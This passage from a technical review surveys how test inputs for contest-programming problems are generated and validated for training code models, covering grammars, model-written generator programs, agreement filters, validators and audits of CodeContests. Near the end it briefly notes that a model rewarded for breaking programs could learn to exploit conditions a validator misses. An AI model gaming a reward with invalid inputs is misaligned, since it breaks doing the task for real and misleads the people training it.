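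| Gemini, writing tests directly | 271 | 80.15 | 61.25 | 26.62 | 44.18 |
| ChatGPT, writing tests directly | 271 | 91.38 | 78.97 | 37.75 | 63.54 |
| New mutations of public tests | 270 | 79.26 | 45.02 | 17.40 | 28.77* |
| New mutations of private tests | 208 | 63.65 | 33.58 | 17.59 | 28.16* |
| CCFG by Gemini, 1 example in the prompt | 108 | 16.06 | 15.50 | 8.06 | 13.14 |
| CCFG by Gemini, 5 examples | 158 | 46.04 | 44.65 | 24.02 | 39.74 |
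| CCFG by ChatGPT, 1 example | 211 | 67.15 | 66.42 | 32.16 | 54.04 |
| CCFG by ChatGPT, 5 examples | 226 | 78.43 | 77.86 | 37.81 | 65.29 |
| CCFG by CcfgT5, 1 candidate | 132 | 19.57 | 18.82 | 10.08 | 15.90 |
| CCFG by CcfgT5, 10 candidates | 264 | 82.32 | 81.18 | 42.26 | 67.73 |
| CCFG written by hand | 271 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 52.51 | 83.40 |

\* These suites may have more or fewer than ten tests.

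In the table, only about 78% of the mutated tests in CodeContests are valid, even though AlphaCode's team kept a mutated test only when 30 correct solutions agreed on its output. Just 82 of the 271 problems have a test suite with no invalid tests. The new mutations, which alter 30% of the tokens in a test at once, do little better.

Most of the grammars' advantage comes from producing valid inputs. Because invalid suites score zero, dividing set-based effectiveness by set-based validity gives the average share of wrong programs that the fully valid suites expose. That share is 83% for CcfgT5 with ten candidates and 80% for ChatGPT writing tests directly. It is 93% for the mutated CodeContests tests, though those suites are often larger and the valid ones may belong to easier problems. Mutation and direct generation would therefore look much stronger than they do in the table if a good validator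 removed their invalid inputs.

Sung and colleagues argue that a grammar is more likely to yield no tests than invalid ones, but this does not hold for every grammar generator they tested. When ChatGPT wrote the grammars with five examples, 45 problems had no usable suite and 15 had a suite with invalid tests. With CcfgT5 and ten candidates, only 7 problems had no usable suite, while 44 had a suite with invalid tests. Missing tests are easier to handle when building a reward, since a developer can drop the problems that lack them.

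Grammars help when the input format is complicated. On easy formats, the test suites ChatGPT wrote directly were fully valid for 88.68% of problems, compared with 83.65% for CcfgT5. On normal formats, CcfgT5 led by 76.24% to 65.35%. It also led by ten to seven on the eleven problems with hard formats, but that sample is too small to settle much. The comparison used ChatGPT 4 and a Gemini model from the same period, so newer models might well narrow these gaps.

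Even with hand-written grammars, one wrong program in six passed the tests. Mixing test lengths helped, since ten short tests exposed 71.06% of the wrong programs, ten long ones 78.20% and the mixed ten 83.40%. Using all thirty raised this to 88.12%. Many of the remaining misses probably come from the values. In problem 1369C each *a* can lie anywhere between −10⁹ and 10⁹, so a hundred independent draws contain a repeated number in only about one in 400,000 inputs, and a program that mishandles equal numbers will almost always pass. Some slow programs may also have passed, because the team counted a program as too slow only if it exceeded twice the original time limit.

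A grammar can also be too narrow, in the extreme case describing only one valid input. Sung and colleagues therefore measured *generality*, the share of inputs sampled from the hand-written grammar that the model's grammar can parse. CcfgT5's grammars parsed every sampled input for 81.18% of problems, compared with 71.22% for ChatGPT given five examples.

In *SAGE*, Aditi, Park and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open language model on a small number of hand-labeled grammars, then trained it for validity and generality with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm also used to train coding models. SAGE outperformed 17 other models and improved on the previous best result by 15.92 percentage points in grammar validity and 12.34 points in test effectiveness.

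### Conditions that need a solver

Some formats have conditions that counters cannot express. Steinhöfel (2022), in *Electronic Appendix to "Input Invariants"*, gives the example of reStructuredText, a markup language in which the row of symbols underlining each title must be at least as long as the title. ISLa, the accompanying tool, lets a tester add such a condition to a grammar as a logical formula. It then calls an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical formulas.

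The tester only has to state the conditions an input must meet, not work out how to construct one. But solvers of this kind are slow on text, and the conditions can be hard to state. *Fuzzing MLIR Compilers with Custom Mutation Synthesis* (2024), which proposes a rival method, tried ISLa on a format that compilers use internally. A graduate student spent at least five hours writing the grammar and constraints, then several days debugging them. The solver often stalled when asked for more than ten inputs, and none of the inputs it produced were valid. *Synthesizing Precise Protocol Specs from Natural Language for Effective Test Generation* (2025) uses language models for part of this work. They extract the elements of a network protocol from its written standard and turn them into a formal specification, using an existing implementation to refine it.

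Fandango replaces the solver with evolutionary search. It starts from a population of random inputs that follow the grammar and scores each by how nearly it satisfies the constraints, which testers write in Python. It keeps the best, regenerates parts of some inputs, exchanges parts between others, and repeats. It can therefore improve near misses instead of discarding them. If ten numbers must add up to 100 and the score reflects the distance from that sum, ten that add up to 97 are a better starting point than ten that add up to 60. *Search-Based Generation of Complex Inputs with FANDANGO* (2026) reports that all of the tool's outputs are valid and that Fandango runs up to a thousand times faster than the solver-based approach.

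However, Fandango's search tends to find trivial solutions. When Crump and colleagues used it to generate tables in which every row has the same number of fields, it returned only tables with a single row or a single column. When they required three rows and three columns, each table took more than ten seconds to generate. A few lines of combinator code would produce such tables immediately, so a solver is worth using mainly where nobody has found a direct construction.

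Crump and colleagues' version of Fandango, FANDANGO-RS, compiles the grammar into fast Rust code. It also compares inputs on each constraint separately, whereas Fandango adds the scores together, so progress on easy constraints can hide failure on hard ones. For a subset of C, FANDANGO-RS produced 877 varied, valid programs per minute, while Fandango produced none.

### Favoring uncommon inputs

A generator must assign probabilities to a grammar's alternatives, and equal probabilities can skew its output. In the grammar for sums, `digit` is either 0 or a nonzero digit, so half of the digits this rule produces are 0 and each of the others appears once in 18. Crump and colleagues correct this by merging the two levels of choice into ten equally likely options.

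Pavese and colleagues instead learn the odds from sample inputs. They parse the samples and record how often each alternative occurs, which gives it a probability *p*ᵢ. A generator that uses these probabilities produces inputs much like the samples. To get unusual inputs, they invert the probabilities:

*p*′ᵢ = (1/*p*ᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/*p*ⱼ)

Inverting the grammar swaps the probabilities of two alternatives that had 90% and 10%. An alternative that never occurred would have infinite weight, so the unseen alternatives share all the probability. After the single sample `1*(2+3)`, the inverted grammar never uses 1, 2 or 3 and picks each of the other seven digits with probability 1/7. It is also more likely to produce subtraction, division and signs. Since the inverted rules can loop forever, the generator finishes by the shortest route after a set number of replacements.

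On JavaScript, this method found legal but rare constructions, such as `const [c, y, y] = [];`, that crashed Rhino, Mozilla's JavaScript engine. But the grammar guarantees only the form of an input. Pavese and colleagues' list of unusual arithmetic expressions includes `6 / 0`, which would be invalid for any problem that rules out division by zero. *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation* (2025) repeatedly adjusts the odds using test results to steer the inputs toward the tester's goal.

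### Generators with a proof

A generator program may itself contain a bug and print invalid inputs after all. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, rule this out with a machine-checked proof. Their benchmark contains 1,006 LeetCode and Codeforces problems, each with a precondition in formal logic. A language model writes a generator *G*, which takes some parameters *p* and returns an input, together with a proof that

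for every permitted *p*, the input *G*(*p*) satisfies the precondition.

Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs in the language Rust, must accept the proof before anyone runs the generator.

LeetCode problem 34, which asks where a target number first and last appears in a sorted list, shows what such a proof involves. The list may hold up to 100,000 numbers between −10⁹ and 10⁹. A generator could start with a small number and repeatedly append the previous number plus a random gap of zero or more, never going above 10⁹. The proof would show that if the list is sorted and within the limits before a step, it still is afterwards. Every finished list is therefore sorted and within the limits, whatever its length and gaps.

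Xie and colleagues ask the model to write two kinds of generator. Random generators are meant to give broad coverage, for instance by inserting, removing or changing elements while keeping a list sorted. Adversarial generators are meant to expose likely mistakes, such as off-by-one errors, mishandled duplicates and overflow. Together they produce an average of 246.4 different tests per problem.

Proofs remain difficult for language models. In tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.5 proved existing solutions correct for 13.82% of problems on its first attempt, and for 48.5% of a sample of 200 problems after up to ten rounds of repair. Proving that a generator respects a few limits is usually much easier than proving that an algorithm finds the best answer. Verus also supports only part of Rust, so the team excluded problems that need decimal numbers or complex data structures. After they also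 excluded problems whose solutions they could not verify in time, 1,006 of the 3,654 problems they screened remained.

The guarantee depends on the precondition being written correctly. Two experts reviewed every precondition in the benchmark, and 14 needed correction. If the precondition for problem 1369C omitted the rule that the *b*'s add up to *n*, Verus would accept a generator that breaks this rule in nearly every input. A precondition can also be too strict. LeetCode problem 34 allows an empty list, and a precondition that required at least one number would keep that case out of the tests.

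The proof also doesn't require the generator to produce varied inputs. A generator that always returns the list `[0]` with the target 0 satisfies the precondition of problem 34, and its proof is trivial. Xie and colleagues report that their tests execute 99.60% of the lines in the verified solutions, but line coverage is a weak check. A single pair of lists with one common element executes every line of the reference solution to HumanEval's problem 58, whose original tests still missed ChatGPT's bug. A verified generator could produce thousands of different sorted lists with no repeated numbers, and a program that finds the first position of the target but not the last would pass on all of them.

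## How do language models write generator programs?

Every problem has its own input format, so a grammar or a proof takes new work for each problem. A language model can do this work by reading the problem statement and writing a *generator program* in an ordinary programming language, which prints inputs for that one problem.

### Asking for inputs directly

For TACO, a 2023 collection of 26,433 programming problems, a language model wrote the test inputs directly instead of a program to generate them. Wang and colleagues point out that this produces only small inputs, because a model cannot write out a graph with a million vertices. Even a tree, the sparsest connected graph, would need 999,999 edges, or about 14 million characters. Many models split numbers into pieces of up to three digits, so the digits alone would take about four million tokens.

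Large inputs matter because many wrong programs fail only because they are too slow. Of the wrong programs that He and colleagues collected from three language models, 30.0% failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of the wrong programs by human contestants.

Models also break constraints when they write test inputs directly. If the first line of an input specifies 200 numbers, the model has to keep count while it writes them. In Sung and colleagues' comparison, about one in five of the suites that ChatGPT wrote directly contained an invalid test.

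When a language model writes a program instead of the inputs themselves, the size of the inputs is no longer limited by how much the model can write, since a loop that prints a million edges is no longer than one that prints ten. The inputs can still be invalid, because the model can misread the problem. One overlooked condition can spoil every input the program prints, but correcting a few lines of code fixes the mistake in all of them.

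### The CodeContests+ generator

For CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues had a language model work through each problem in four steps:

1. List the conditions that the problem statement places on the input.
2. Think of mistakes that contestants might make, and design inputs that would expose them.
3. Write a C++ program that prints one input. The program takes options, such as the size of the input and the kind of structure.
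4. Write about 20 commands that run the program with different options, from small inputs to large ones and through all the special structures.

The program uses testlib, a Codeforces library that contest organizers use to prepare tests. Wang and colleagues adapted it to make it easier for language models to use. A validator checks the inputs, and the model receives any validation errors, compilation errors and timeouts, then revises the program and the commands.

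A small example shows how one program serves many commands. Take the problem of ordering the nodes of a directed graph so that every arrow points forward. The input gives the number of nodes and arrows, then the arrows, which must not form a cycle. A generator could look like this:

```
read the options n, m and type from the command
order = the numbers 1 to n in random order
if type is "chain":
    arrows = order[1]→order[2], order[2]→order[3], …, order[n−1]→order[n]
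else:
    arrows = m different pairs order[i]→order[j] with i < j, drawn at random
print n and the number of arrows, then each arrow on its own line
```

Here are two commands, with invented random draws:

| | `gen -n 4 -m 3 -type random` | `gen -n 5 -type chain` |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 2, 5, 1, 3, 4 |
| Arrows | 3→4, 1→2, 3→1 | 2→5, 5→1, 1→3, 3→4 |
| Printed input | `4 3 ⏎ 3 4 ⏎ 1 2 ⏎ 3 1` | `5 4 ⏎ 2 5 ⏎ 5 1 ⏎ 1 3 ⏎ 3 4` |

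Every arrow goes from an earlier node to a later one in the random order, so the graph can never contain a cycle. Changing the 5 in the second command to 1000000 produces a million-node graph, which no model could print directly.

### Reproducing and multiplying tests

A program computes its random numbers from a starting value called the *seed*, so the same seed always gives the same numbers. In CodeContests+ the seed is a hash of the command, a number computed from its text, so running the same command again prints the same input. Wang and colleagues also require testlib's random number generator rather than the standard C++ one, so the result doesn't depend on the machine. A dataset can then store a short program and a list of commands instead of many megabytes of tests.

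The model may not set the seed itself. Anyone who wants another input of the same kind adds a meaningless label to the end of the command. The program ignores the label, but the hash changes, and the seed with it. Wang and colleagues released five versions of the tests, from 1x to 5x, by running each command one to five times:

| Version | 1x | 2x | 3x | 4x | 5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tests per problem | 25 | 44 | 62 | 80 | 98 |

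Each further round adds only 18 or 19 tests, so about seven of the original 25 yield no new ones. Presumably some commands can print only one input, as `gen -n 1 -type chain` does in the example above.

A new seed also doesn't change the kind of structure a command specifies. The chain command prints a chain every time, with the nodes numbered differently. If none of the 20 commands specifies a particular unusual structure, running them all five times will seldom produce it. A suite's coverage therefore depends mainly on the options and commands the model wrote.

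### A generator with a silent bug

Wang and colleagues publish one model-written generator in full, for Codeforces problem 152E. The input describes a garden of at most 200 squares, each with between 1 and 1,000 flowers, and marks up to seven squares as important. A program must lay concrete that covers and connects all the important squares while destroying as few flowers as possible. The generator has six types of garden:

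| Type | Flowers per square | Position of the important squares | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| `random` | random | random | 7 |
| `corners` | random | corners first, then random | 3 |
| `line` | random | row by row from the top left | 4 |
| `block` | random | row by row from the top left | 4 |
| `allmin` | 1 | random | 1 |
| `allmax` | 1,000 | random | 1 |

The types `line` and `block` do the same thing. A comment describes a block of squares in the top left corner, but the loop below it is a copy of the one for `line`. All the printed inputs are valid, so the model gets no error message that could lead it to correct the mistake.

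In all eight tests from these two types, the important squares lie side by side. The best plan is then to cover only those squares, so a program that can't find a route between distant squares would pass these tests. The other commands include several large gardens with scattered squares, so the suite does test routes. But `allmax` appears only with a five-by-five garden. No test combines the largest garden with the largest numbers, although the generator would accept `-n 10 -m 20 -k 7 -type allmax`.

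### HardTestGen's instructions for valid inputs

In HARDTESTGEN (He et al.), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes small inputs directly, which works well at that size. It produces ten inputs of at most 300 characters each, modeled on the examples in the problem statement. For larger inputs, it writes a range-based generator, a Python function that returns a random input within the problem's limits, and the pipeline runs this function 20 times. Some problems get further generators that target particular outputs or likely failures.

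The range-based function takes no arguments, so the caller can't choose the size of a case. The function draws the size from the full range that the problem allows, so small cases tend to be rare and the ten direct inputs are a useful complement.

Generating tests cost an average of $0.23 per problem in OpenAI charges, including a checker where the problem needs one. That comes to about $6,100 for all 26,600 problems in the dataset.

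The prompt contains a reference solution and a validator as well as the problem statement, because He and colleagues found that both make valid inputs more likely. It also teaches the model how to build difficult conditions into the generator. One of its examples is a problem about *n* sticks that cannot form a convex polygon, which means that the longest stick is at least as long as all the others together. Of random sets of ten sticks, only about one in 360,000 meets this condition. The prompt recommends a direct construction:

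1. Draw the longest stick, for example 20.
2. Draw a total for the other sticks that is no larger, for example 13.
3. Split the total at random, for example into 6, 4 and 3.
4. Shuffle all the sticks.

In another example, the input is a list of sums computed from a hidden permutation, and the program must recover the permutation. Few lists of numbers can be produced this way, so the prompt includes an instruction to draw the permutation first and compute the sums from it.

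The prompt warns against `while` loops, especially loops that keep drawing until a condition holds, because they may never end. For example, if the graph generator above drew pairs until it had *m* different arrows, a command for seven arrows between four nodes would run forever, since only six pairs point forward. If a condition would take too long to enforce, the prompt allows the model to ignore it, and the validator has to catch the resulting errors.

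### Repairing a generator or writing another

Many generator programs fail on the first attempt. A pipeline can then return the error to the model, as CodeContests+ does, or discard the program and ask for a new one.

In *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a language model uses feedback to repair its generator programs. For each problem, it writes one program that produces 80 candidate regular inputs and another that produces 20 candidate corner cases. If a program crashes, the model receives the error log and rewrites the program. The pipeline then runs two reference solutions on every input and keeps the input if their outputs agree. The model also receives feedback about disagreements, timeouts and excessive memory use.

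Two rounds of rewriting produced enough tests for about 80% of the problems. A third round helped few others, so Fu and colleagues stopped there. The final dataset has 27,965 of the 28,315 problems that entered the pipeline, with an average of 86 tests per problem. Many problems therefore seem to have stayed in the dataset without the full 100 tests.

The corner-case program may generate invalid inputs, which Fu and colleagues count among the typical corner cases. Testing them makes sense for ordinary software, which should handle bad input gracefully, but on contest problems they can make correct programs fail. If the two reference solutions happen to give the same output for an invalid input, it stays in the suite.

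*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, from Meta, describes a pipeline in which a 32-billion-parameter model receives the problem statement and one correct human solution, then writes ten separate generators. Each is a Python class with four methods, for edge cases, small cases, large cases and cases like the examples. To test correctness, the pipeline calls the edge, small and example methods five times each. To test speed, it calls the large method in place of the small one. Ten generators with 15 inputs each give up to 150 tests per problem. The pipeline accepts a generator's 15 inputs only if at least two human solutions give the same outputs on all of them, so one bad input can cause the other 14 to be rejected.

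| | Correctness tests | Speed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 3,929 | 3,061 |
| Generators accepted | 73.00% | 76.82% |
| Problems with at least one accepted generator | 90.30% | 93.24% |
| Accepted tests | 430,215 | 352,740 |

Failures cluster on particular problems, which limits the benefit of simply trying again. All ten generators failed for 382 of the 3,929 problems, whereas all ten would fail for only about two problems in a million if each had a 73% chance of success regardless of the problem. Perhaps the model misreads the same condition every time, or the problem has several correct answers, so human solutions disagree on valid inputs. More attempts won't help much in such cases, but an error message might at least show what went wrong.

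Repeated sampling adds variety, since ten programs are likely to contain more ideas than one. Reinforcement learning can narrow the range of programs that a model writes, so the Meta team used a version of the model from before that training.

Even the speed tests are often short. In the final training set, their median length is 928 characters, input and output combined, compared with 36 for the correctness tests. One reason is that the call schedule takes only five of every 15 inputs from the method for large cases.

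A pipeline can also combine the two approaches. *Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that solves contest problems and builds tests for its own draft solutions. The system repairs its testlib generator repeatedly, but if too few of the resulting tests pass an independent check, it discards them and starts again with a different method for computing the expected outputs.

### How laboratories use generators in training

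Moonshot AI built a pipeline of this kind to train Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from January 2025. The model wrote the generators using CYaRon, an open-source Python library that produces random test data for programming olympiads. *X-Coder* (2026) also uses CYaRon and says the library can generate structures such as graphs, trees, polygons and strings. The model can therefore call a tested function to generate a random tree instead of writing its own.

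Moonshot's prompt contained instructions for CYaRon and the problem statement. Each generator produced 50 tests, and the team ran ten correct submissions on each test, keeping it if at least seven gave the same output. A problem entered the training set if at least nine of ten submissions passed all the tests that remained. The team reported the yield for a sample of 1,000 contest problems:

| Stage | Problems left | Share of the previous stage |
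|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,000 | |
| No special checker needed | about 614 | 61% |
| At least 40 of the 50 tests valid | 463 | 75% |
| At least nine of ten submissions pass | 323 | 70% |

The largest loss, 386 problems, came from Moonshot's focus on problems where comparing outputs is enough, not from the generators. Of the 614 problems that remained, 53% reached the training set. CodeContests+ and HARDTESTGEN have a model write checkers for problems where comparing outputs is not enough.

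That is far below the 99% of problems that Fu and colleagues kept, but the difference is weak evidence of which model wrote better generators, because the filters differed. Moonshot required at least 40 good tests and near-unanimous agreement among ten submissions, while Fu and colleagues required two solutions to agree on each input. The Meta pipeline falls in between, with 2,723 problems, or 69% of those that entered test generation, surviving its later filters. When hundreds of thousands of problems are available, a strict filter may well be worthwhile even if it removes half of them.

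Other pipelines use CYaRon but divide the work differently. *rStar-Coder* (2025) has the model write two functions. The first takes the problem size as an argument and returns nothing if that size is out of range, and the second checks the finished input. The pipeline can then generate small and large inputs with the same code, much as CodeContests+ does with its commands. *X-Coder* has the model write a single program that produces all the test files in one run, with at least five kinds of test and a fixed seed.

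*PaCoRe* (2026) describes a model trained partly on about 5,000 Codeforces problems. In a pipeline inspired by CodeContests+, language models produced new tests, and the team checked them against correct and incorrect submissions. In these experiments, a reward based on the share of tests passed worked significantly better than an all-or-nothing reward. Luo and colleagues had rejected partial credit for DeepCoder, so laboratories that produce tests in similar ways still disagree on how to use them.

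*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes generators for 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote several Python programs for each problem, each printing one input. The prompt specifies large, varied and adversarial inputs that make inefficient programs exceed the time limit, and includes a worked example with several generators.

The problem in that example gives a string and a number *k*. A program must count the substrings in which each letter present appears exactly *k* times and neighboring letters are at most two places apart in the alphabet. The first sample generator prints ten strings of 10,000 random letters, each with a random *k* between 1 and 10,000. Each letter occurs about 385 times per string, and almost never more than 500 times. But *k* is above 500 in 95% of cases, which makes the correct answer 0. A program that always printed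 0 would therefore be right on nearly all of these strings, though they may still be useful for measuring speed.

Another generator in the same prompt prints a single letter repeated up to 100,000 times. Any *k* copies in a row then form a substring that counts, so the answer is never 0 and the lazy program fails. DeepSeek also filtered the generated tests. It first used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, then kept only the tests that at least one incorrect submission failed.

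## What do invalid inputs do to the reward, and how are they kept out?

A problem statement specifies what programmers may assume about the input. A correct program relies on those assumptions, so its behavior is unpredictable on an input that violates them.

Take again the problem of ordering the nodes of a directed graph so that every arrow points forward. Wang and colleagues use it to illustrate invalid inputs, because the statement rules out cycles. Suppose a generator nevertheless prints the cycle 1→2, 2→3, 3→1. No correct order exists, and three programs that are right on every valid graph can do three different things:

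| Method | Result on the cycle |
|---|---|
| Print any node with no incoming arrows, remove it, and stop when no such node is left | Prints nothing |
| Follow the arrows as far as possible from node 1, then print the nodes in reverse order of completion | Prints `1 2 3` |
| Keep searching for a node with no incoming arrows until all nodes are printed | Runs forever |

If the reference solution uses the second method, the expected output is `1 2 3`, and the tests reject correct programs that use either of the other two. A checker that inspects the order itself would reject all three.

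This lowers the average reward and also changes which correct programs training favors. Suppose a group of eight programs contains four correct ones, two using each of two methods. Accurate tests would give each correct program an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. With the cycle in the suite, the two programs that work like the reference solution get +1.73, and the other two correct programs get −0.58, the same as the wrong ones. Training then pushes the model toward the reference solution's method, although the other is equally good. Zhou and colleagues describe such tests as polluting the training data, because they penalize valid reasoning. *Invalid-input pollution* is the presence of invalid inputs in a test suite.

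Wang and colleagues write that invalid tests can also cause false positives. Under an all-or-nothing reward, this happens only indirectly, when an invalid test takes the place of a valid one that would have caught a bug.

### How small error rates add up

If a correct program fails each of *n* tests with probability *q*, independently of the others, it passes the whole suite with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 100 tests and a 1% chance of failure on each, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the suite rejects 63% of correct programs. The table gives the share rejected for other values:

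| Chance of failure per test | 10 tests | 25 tests | 100 tests | 200 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 22.2% | 63.4% | 86.6% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 72.3% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

To accept 95% of correct programs, a suite of 100 tests can afford a failure rate of only about 1 in 2,000 per test.

Failures are not independent, since every program faces the same tests. Suppose that 1% of tests are invalid and that each invalid test fails every correct program. The average rejection rate for correct programs stays at 63%, but now all correct programs are rejected on 63% of the problems and none on the other 37%. A problem on which every program fails gives the model no false signal, and a developer can spot it because no program ever passes. Tests that fail only some correct programs are harder to notice and do give the model false signals.

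### What audits of CodeContests found

Many of the tests in CodeContests, AlphaCode's dataset, are invalid. Wang and colleagues had a language model write a validator for each of the 11,690 problems they kept, then ran the validators on the dataset's 1.18 million tests. Only 67.1% passed, which leaves about 33 invalid tests among the average problem's 101.

The true share may differ somewhat, because a model-written validator can accept invalid inputs or reject valid ones. Sung and colleagues' hand-written grammars accepted about 78% of the mutated tests in a smaller sample.

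A second audit by Wang and colleagues, which doesn't depend on validators, ran the tests on 1.72 million human submissions to 10,166 problems, with up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem. On more than 4,000 of the problems, the tests accepted at most 10% of the correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of the incorrect ones. Judged only by how many wrong programs they catch, these test suites would rank among the best in the dataset, but a model in training could hardly ever earn a reward on them.

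Zhou and colleagues found much the same with a different sample. On 7,538 problems, the CodeContests tests rejected 46.3% of correct human submissions.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) came across the problem in *Large Language Monkeys*, while studying how often a model succeeds if it gets up to 10,000 attempts. They ran each problem's tests on the solutions that CodeContests lists as correct. Of the 122 test-split problems with Python 3 solutions, 35 had at least one listed solution that failed. Many of those 35 may still accept most correct programs, but success on them depends partly on luck, as Brown and colleagues point out, because a correct program must also happen to print the expected output.

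Li and colleagues, who created the dataset, had checked its quality by hand and found that only 2 of 50 accepted programs were wrong. That result is compatible with the later audits because the manual check covered only programs that had passed the tests, so it could not reveal correct programs that the tests had rejected.

### Invalid input or missing checker?

Wang et al. and Brown et al. both trace the rejections to two causes. Some tests violate the problem's constraints, such as a mutated input with a zero where the problem statement specifies a positive integer. Other tests are valid but have several correct outputs, and CodeContests accepts only one because it has no special checkers.

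Neither team reports how many problems each cause affects. Wang and colleagues estimate that a quarter of Codeforces problems have more than one correct answer. If that holds for the 10,166 problems in their audit, about 2,500 need a special checker. Missing checkers could then explain at most about 2,500 of the 4,000 problems whose tests reject nearly every correct submission, and invalid inputs are the most likely explanation for most of the rest. This estimate is rough because the dataset also draws on sites other than Codeforces, where the share may differ.

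The two causes need different remedies. In the valid graph with arrows 1→2 and 1→3, both `1 2 3` and `1 3 2` are correct orders, so a suite that expects the first will reject a correct program that prints the second. Deleting every graph with more than one correct order would stop these false rejections, but it would also remove almost every interesting graph, leaving only those in which a chain of arrows runs through all the nodes. A checker that accepts any correct order fixes the problem and keeps the test. A graph with a cycle has no correct order, so no checker can help and the input must be removed.

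When known-correct programs disagree, the examples in the problem statement can help identify the cause. The examples are almost always valid inputs, so if the programs disagree on them, the comparison of outputs is probably at fault. If the programs agree on the examples but disagree on many generated tests, invalid inputs become more likely, though the comparison could still be at fault if each example happens to have only one correct answer.

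### Preconditions written by hand

The most direct defense is to write the precondition as code. For HumanEval+, Liu and colleagues added assertions such as `assert n > 0`, which they call contracts, to the reference solutions. Problem 69 needs only two, which check that the list is not empty and that all its numbers are positive. Contracts can also go into the prompt to tell the model what it may assume. HumanEval's descriptions often don't specify this, so a capable model can fail a test because it guessed a different rule.

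Writing contracts by hand, as the team did for 83 of the 164 tasks, is practical for a benchmark but not for a training set. At ten minutes per problem, writing them for the 11,690 problems in CodeContests+ would take one person about a year of full-time work. Hand-written contracts also contain mistakes, and EvalPlus later corrected some of its own.

Liu and colleagues define a valid input by what the reference solution requires, which risks treating the solution's bugs as requirements. If a reference solution crashes on an empty list because of a bug, a contract written to match the code would exclude empty lists and hide the bug. Some of HumanEval's original solutions did mishandle such edge cases, and the team rewrote them, which reduces this risk.

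Sometimes the problem statement doesn't settle whether an input is valid. HumanEval's problem 18 asks how many times one string occurs in another. For `abc` and the empty string, a program might reasonably return 4 (one match before each letter and one at the end), 3 or 0. *DevIntent* (2026), a study of how often generated code violates developers' intent, built tests for 49 HumanEval problems and ran the HumanEval+ reference solutions on them. This exposed a faulty test for problem 18 that involved an empty substring, and the researchers deleted it because the convention is ambiguous. It also exposed a wrong expected median for problem 47, which no check on inputs could have found.

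### Agreement among correct solutions

A team that lacks written preconditions can instead keep only the inputs on which several correct programs agree. AlphaCode's filter required 30 solutions to agree, while Klear-CodeTest, by Fu and colleagues, requires only two and uses no validator. In HARDTESTGEN, He and colleagues run up to eight human-written solutions and look for two that agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

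The 90% rule mainly tests whether the solutions are reliable enough to supply expected outputs. Eight programs form 28 pairs, and only one pair has to agree. He et al. therefore use a validator to judge individual inputs before applying the rule.

An invalid input can pass an agreement filter. Fu and colleagues' prompt for corner cases suggests an empty tree, with *n* = 0, although many tree problems guarantee at least one node. Two C++ solutions may both read the 0, skip their loops and print 0. Because they agree, the input stays in the suite, and a correct Python program that starts by looking up the first node crashes on it.

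The number of solutions makes a large difference. Suppose that a certain share of correct programs deviates from the usual output on an invalid input, each in its own way, and that the pipeline picks its solutions at random. The input survives the filter with these probabilities:

| Correct programs that deviate | Two solutions must agree | 30 solutions must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 74% |
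| 5% | 90% | 21% |
| 20% | 64% | 0.1% |

A check against 30 solutions reliably removes an input that makes a fifth of correct programs fail, but it usually keeps one that makes a hundredth fail. These small errors add up. If each of 100 tests wrongly fails its own random 2.3% of correct programs, only one correct program in ten passes them all, and each of those tests has an even chance of surviving the check. This could explain some of the 4,000 nearly unsolvable problems in CodeContests, despite AlphaCode's strict filter. Another reason is that the team filtered only the mutated inputs, not the tests it had collected from contest sites, which can also reject correct programs on problems with several valid answers.

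Real solutions are also more alike than random draws would be. Thirty C++ programs that read their input the same way provide far fewer than thirty independent checks, so a panel with several languages and algorithms should catch more invalid inputs.

The filter also removes valid inputs on which correct programs give different outputs. Fu and colleagues see this as an advantage over a validator, because an input can satisfy every condition and still lead to inconsistent verdicts if a problem has several answers or rounding errors. They add special checkers for such problems. Without one, an agreement filter removes both an invalid graph with a cycle and a valid graph with two correct orders, because correct programs can disagree on either.

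### Validators written by language models

A validator checks an input against the problem's conditions, regardless of how any solution reacts to it. In CodeContests+, a language model lists all the conditions on the input, including number ranges, format and structure, and writes a C++ program that checks them.

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) prints a validator of this type for a problem about a tree whose nodes carry numbers. It works through the input from top to bottom:

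1. Read *n*, which must lie between 2 and 100,000.
2. Read *n* − 1 edges. Reject any edge that joins a node to itself or repeats an earlier edge.
3. Reject any edge between two nodes that earlier edges already connect, since it would close a cycle.
4. Check that every node is connected to node 1.
5. Read *n* numbers within the permitted range, and make sure that nothing follows them.

The fourth step is harmless but redundant, because *n* − 1 edges without a cycle always connect *n* nodes. The validator flagged two existing tests. One contained a 0, although the statement allows only numbers from 1 to 10¹⁸.

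In CodeContests+, the model receives an error report on its generator that includes the broken condition and, where possible, the line. HARDTESTGEN's validators are Python functions that return only true or false, and the pipeline discards the invalid inputs. Discarding is simpler, but it can remove a whole category of tests. If the part of a generator that makes dense graphs always repeats an edge, the filter deletes every dense graph. An error report gives the model a chance to fix the repeated edge and keep the dense graphs.

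Human problem setters need such checks too. Wang and colleagues mention that Problem J of the 2007 ICPC World Finals, a leading university contest, had an incorrect test because of a setter's mistake. Validators have since become a standard part of automated pipelines. In Li and colleagues' contest-solving system *Solvita*, for example, a certified test suite consists of four programs: a validator, a generator, a checker and a solver.

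A validator matters even more when a model is rewarded for breaking other programs, since an invalid input is often the easiest way to do that. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a model judges whether a candidate program is correct and, if not, writes a Python program that prints an input on which the candidate fails. A validator rejects any input that violates the problem's conditions. If the validator missed a condition, a model trained on this task could learn to produce inputs that violate it.

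### Conditions that the validator misses

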